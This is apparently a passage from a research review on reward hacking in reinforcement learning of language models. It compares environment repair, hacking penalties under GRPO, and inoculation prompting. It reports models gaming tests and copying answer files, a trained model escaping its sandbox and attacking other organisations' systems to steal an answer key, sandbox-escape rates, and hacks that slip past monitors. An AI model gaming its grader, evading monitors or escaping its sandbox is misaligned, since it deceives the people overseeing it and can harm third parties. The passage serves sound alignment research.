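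Repairs can also introduce errors. Zarov and colleagues had to fix 23 repositories where checks blocked legitimate programs or the environment hid results the model should have seen. A legitimate solution that wrongly scores zero gets a negative advantage whenever another attempt in its group passes, so an overly strict check can train a model to avoid legitimate solutions.

### Do repairs improve behaviour?

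In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured the effect of hardening environments, which means making them harder to exploit. The study gave multi-step tasks, such as picking out certain entries from a large log, to 13 models that had finished training. In the ordinary version of that task, a folder beside the log contained the answers. OpenAI's o3 found the folder and copied the answers in two tool calls, whereas doing the task honestly takes about eight.

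The hardened version restricted access to such files, protected the grader, checked each step and randomised intermediate outputs. Exploits fell from 6.5% of attempts to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the restrictions didn't interfere with legitimate solutions. Protecting the grader helped most, but on its own it cut exploits by only 41.5%.

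In a second comparison, the loopholes stayed the same but the honest work was harder, with more data, tighter limits and misleading files. None of the 13 models hacked less on the harder versions. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Exploits on standard tasks | Exploits on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
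| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance, but the pattern across all 13 models very likely isn't. The pattern also fits the earlier formula for the gain from selective hacking, $p(1-s)$, where $p$ is the hackable share and $s$ is the honest success rate. If a developer halves the hackable share from 10% to 5%, but harder tasks reduce honest success from 70% to 40%, the gain stays at 0.03. Developers who keep making their tasks harder may have to keep repairing environments just to hold the incentive to hack steady.

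Thaman did not train any models, so these results show that hardening removes opportunities to hack, not that it makes a model less inclined to. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on inclination in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They used reinforcement learning to train one of Anthropic's larger models on 80 production environments that the company knew to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. The checkpoint it started from never made such attacks. The trained model seemed aligned when there was no clear grader.

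This is strong evidence that leaving flaws in place can be dangerous, but it doesn't show how much a partial repair would help. Qi and colleagues concentrated the hackable environments, whereas production mixtures also contain many environments without known flaws. A useful control would be to train the same checkpoint on the same 80 environments after repairing them.

Anthropic's newer models have behaved better on some tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems during security tests. In simulations based on such incidents, Claude Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. The company suspects that reward hacking mainly explains the differences and believes its repairs helped, but it has not confirmed the cause. On a test of severely harmful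 actions, results did not improve steadily as environments got cleaner. Opus 5 (31%) and Mythos 5.1 (33%) did much better than Mythos 5 (82%) but worse than the older Opus 4.6 (21%).

The assessment's one controlled comparison tested adding honest environments rather than repairing hackable ones. Some were ordinary tasks altered so that a legitimate obstacle made them impossible, and the model earned reward only for accepting failure. A run with more of these environments scored 2.8 out of 10 for biased reasoning, such as arguing its way around a rule, while the released Mythos 5, trained from the same checkpoint, scored 4.1 (lower is better). The environments may not explain the whole gap, because the released model's rewards had also changed to penalise needless questions. Still, these altered tasks are close to the matched honest environments that the interleaving experiments suggest should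 work best.

### Discarding and penalising detected hacks

If a monitor catches a hack during training, the developer can leave the attempt out of the update, score it as a failure, or score it lower than a failure. Under GRPO, this choice also affects the other attempts in the group. Suppose three of eight attempts hack and the other five fail without hacking. The table shows the advantages when the monitor catches all three hacks, and the advantage of the missed hack when it catches only two.

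| Treatment of detected hacks | Each hack, if all are caught | Each honest failure, if all are caught | A missed hack, if two are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Discard | No update | 0 | +2.24 |
| Score 0 | 0 | 0 | +2.65 |
| Score −1 | −1.29 | +0.77 | +1.88 |

Discarding a hack never discourages it. Scoring it zero treats it like a failed hack in an honest environment, so training discourages it only if another attempt in the group succeeds. A score of −1 discourages the hack even when no other attempt succeeds, but it also reinforces honest failures, including any mistakes they contain.

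The main danger, shown in the last column, is that a missed hack gets more reinforcement under each of the three treatments than it would with no monitor, because the monitor has removed competing hacks. This helps explain why the penalised model in the gradient routing experiments moved to a hack that its monitor couldn't detect.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties, negative rewards and inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B. One environment is the coding task whose tests the model can overwrite. The other is a medical conversation that partly rewards sycophancy. The best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. However, the paper identifies imperfect monitors and variation between training runs as continuing problems.

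Some people argue that penalties can work even if many environments remain hackable. A passage in *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compares the problem to policing, where cheating stops once it is no longer worth the risk. Suppose a monitor catches hacks with probability $d$, and a caught hack scores $-c$. If an undetected hack scores 1, hacking beats honest work when

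$$(1-d) - dc > s$$

On tasks that the model solves honestly 5% of the time, a monitor that only cancels the reward ($c = 0$) has to catch at least 95% of hacks to make hacking unprofitable. With a penalty of 1 ($c = 1$), catching 47.5% is enough. A monitor that penalizes hacks can therefore deter hacking better than one that catches more of them but only cancels the reward.

The calculation assumes that the monitor misses hacks at random. If it always misses one type of hack, $d$ is zero for that type and no penalty will discourage it. The LessWrong argument therefore applies only if there is no recognisable set of tasks where cheating is reliably rewarded, and the post proposes a monitor that investigates and adapts. Xiaomi's repeated audits are a step towards such a monitor. But reinforcement learning searches for whatever the monitor misses, so it is hard to be confident that no such set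 of tasks exists.

### Asking for the hack

Inoculation prompting changes the prompt rather than the reward. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) describe adding an instruction such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to training examples where the answer does exactly that. The bad answer then follows the instruction, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction. In four supervised fine-tuning settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour with little loss of the skills the researchers wanted to teach.

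The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that forbidding hacks backfired in Anthropic's 2025 reinforcement learning study. One likely reason is that if a forbidden hack still earns reward, training reinforces disobedience along with the hack. Xiaomi also told its model not to look up existing solutions, but only after closing the known routes to them. A prohibition should do less harm when breaking it rarely earns reward, though neither company tested this directly.

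After inoculation, some prompts can still trigger the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used SFT to train GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. Misalignment came back under harmless prompts that looked nothing like the training prompt, including one that asked the model to be "maximally truth-seeking". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a copy trained on secure code reacted this way.

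Even an instruction opposite to the training prompt can trigger the behaviour. In another experiment, the training data mixed 90 examples whose answers fitted Adolf Hitler's biography with about 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those 90 examples. The researchers then trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. But the behaviour returned at substantial rates when the system prompt told the models never to adopt an unexpected character.

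Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers and found that these cues were weaker when the model had written the answers itself, as it would in reinforcement learning. With the exact inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite prompts had no effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so the method isn't a reliable fix.

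For a model inoculated against reward hacking, the risky cues would be ordinary remarks about tests and scores. A user who writes that passing the tests is all that matters comes close to an inoculation prompt. (No one in these studies tested this after reinforcement learning on hackable tasks.)

### Marking only the suspect data

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues trace the problem to using the same prompt on every training example, so that the model never sees how it should behave without that prompt. As a result, the bad behaviour can appear under other prompts, and the good behaviour may weaken when the training prompt is absent.

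Their alternative, stratified inoculation, puts the prompt only on suspect examples. In one experiment they wanted a model to answer in French, but most of the French answers in its data were also in capital letters. They used SFT on 5,000 training positions:

1. The 3,750 answers in capitals came with the prompt "You write every response in ALL CAPS".
2. The other 1,250 positions repeated 250 distinct answers in normal French.
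3. These normal answers came with varied prompts, such as a neutral instruction, an unrelated fact about snow leopards, or an instruction not to use capitals.

Across five such pairs of wanted and unwanted behaviours, leakage fell to about the level of a model trained only on clean data, and the model kept more of the wanted behaviour than with ordinary inoculation. Using a single neutral prompt on the clean examples reduced leakage only modestly, so the variety of prompts mattered. In the two experiments with harmful advice, emergent misalignment was also lower than with ordinary inoculation.

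The researchers then deliberately mislabelled some of the data. Leakage rose steadily with the error rate when they marked bad examples as safe, but almost nothing changed when they marked safe examples as bad, even though the same error rate then affected three times as many training positions. Dymkiewicz and colleagues therefore recommend marking an example as safe only when it is confidently known not to contain the unwanted behaviour, and inoculating all uncertain examples.

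In an environment mixture, this would mean using ordinary, varied prompts in thoroughly checked environments and an inoculation prompt in the rest. The harmful mistake would then be to mark a hackable environment as safe, as Anthropic's reviewers did when they dismissed correct flags. Reinforcement learning might make this mistake worse, since even one such environment would keep rewarding hacks under ordinary prompts for as long as it stayed in the mixture. But the researchers tested only SFT, with artificial labelling errors, and they don't know whether the separation would survive later reinforcement learning.

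Stratified inoculation also leaves the original prompt as a reliable trigger for the bad behaviour. Adding that prompt to some safe examples made the trigger less reliable. The researchers also tried adding a password to the prompt on bad examples, so that a developer could block the password after training. Both methods make the behaviour harder to trigger but don't remove it.

### Choosing between repair and the alternatives

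When a developer knows how a hack works and can close the loophole, repairing the environment is the best choice. Repair removes the hack's reward under every prompt and doesn't depend on a monitor noticing each attempt. But someone has to find the flaw first. Zarov and colleagues found many types of flaw only by watching the model exploit them, so some hacks had earned reward before anyone could fix the flaws.

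Penalties suit a hack that a developer can recognise but can't easily prevent, such as downloading a solution in a task that needs the network. A developer can use stratified inoculation on an environment they suspect is flawed without knowing what the flaw is. It is therefore the most natural fit for unknown flaws, but it has the least evidence from reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues recommend combining monitoring, inoculation and attempts to break environments, because they expect some hacks to get through whatever developers do. None of these studies has compared repair, penalties and stratified inoculation on the same mixture, so the best way to divide effort between them is unknown.

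Even perfect repairs might not be enough. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that seek apparent success, and expresses doubt about how much of this would disappear if developers perfected the incentives in today's environments. The structure of some environments may itself reward looking successful. A developer would then have no loophole to close or distinct hack to penalise, and would have to replace the tasks.
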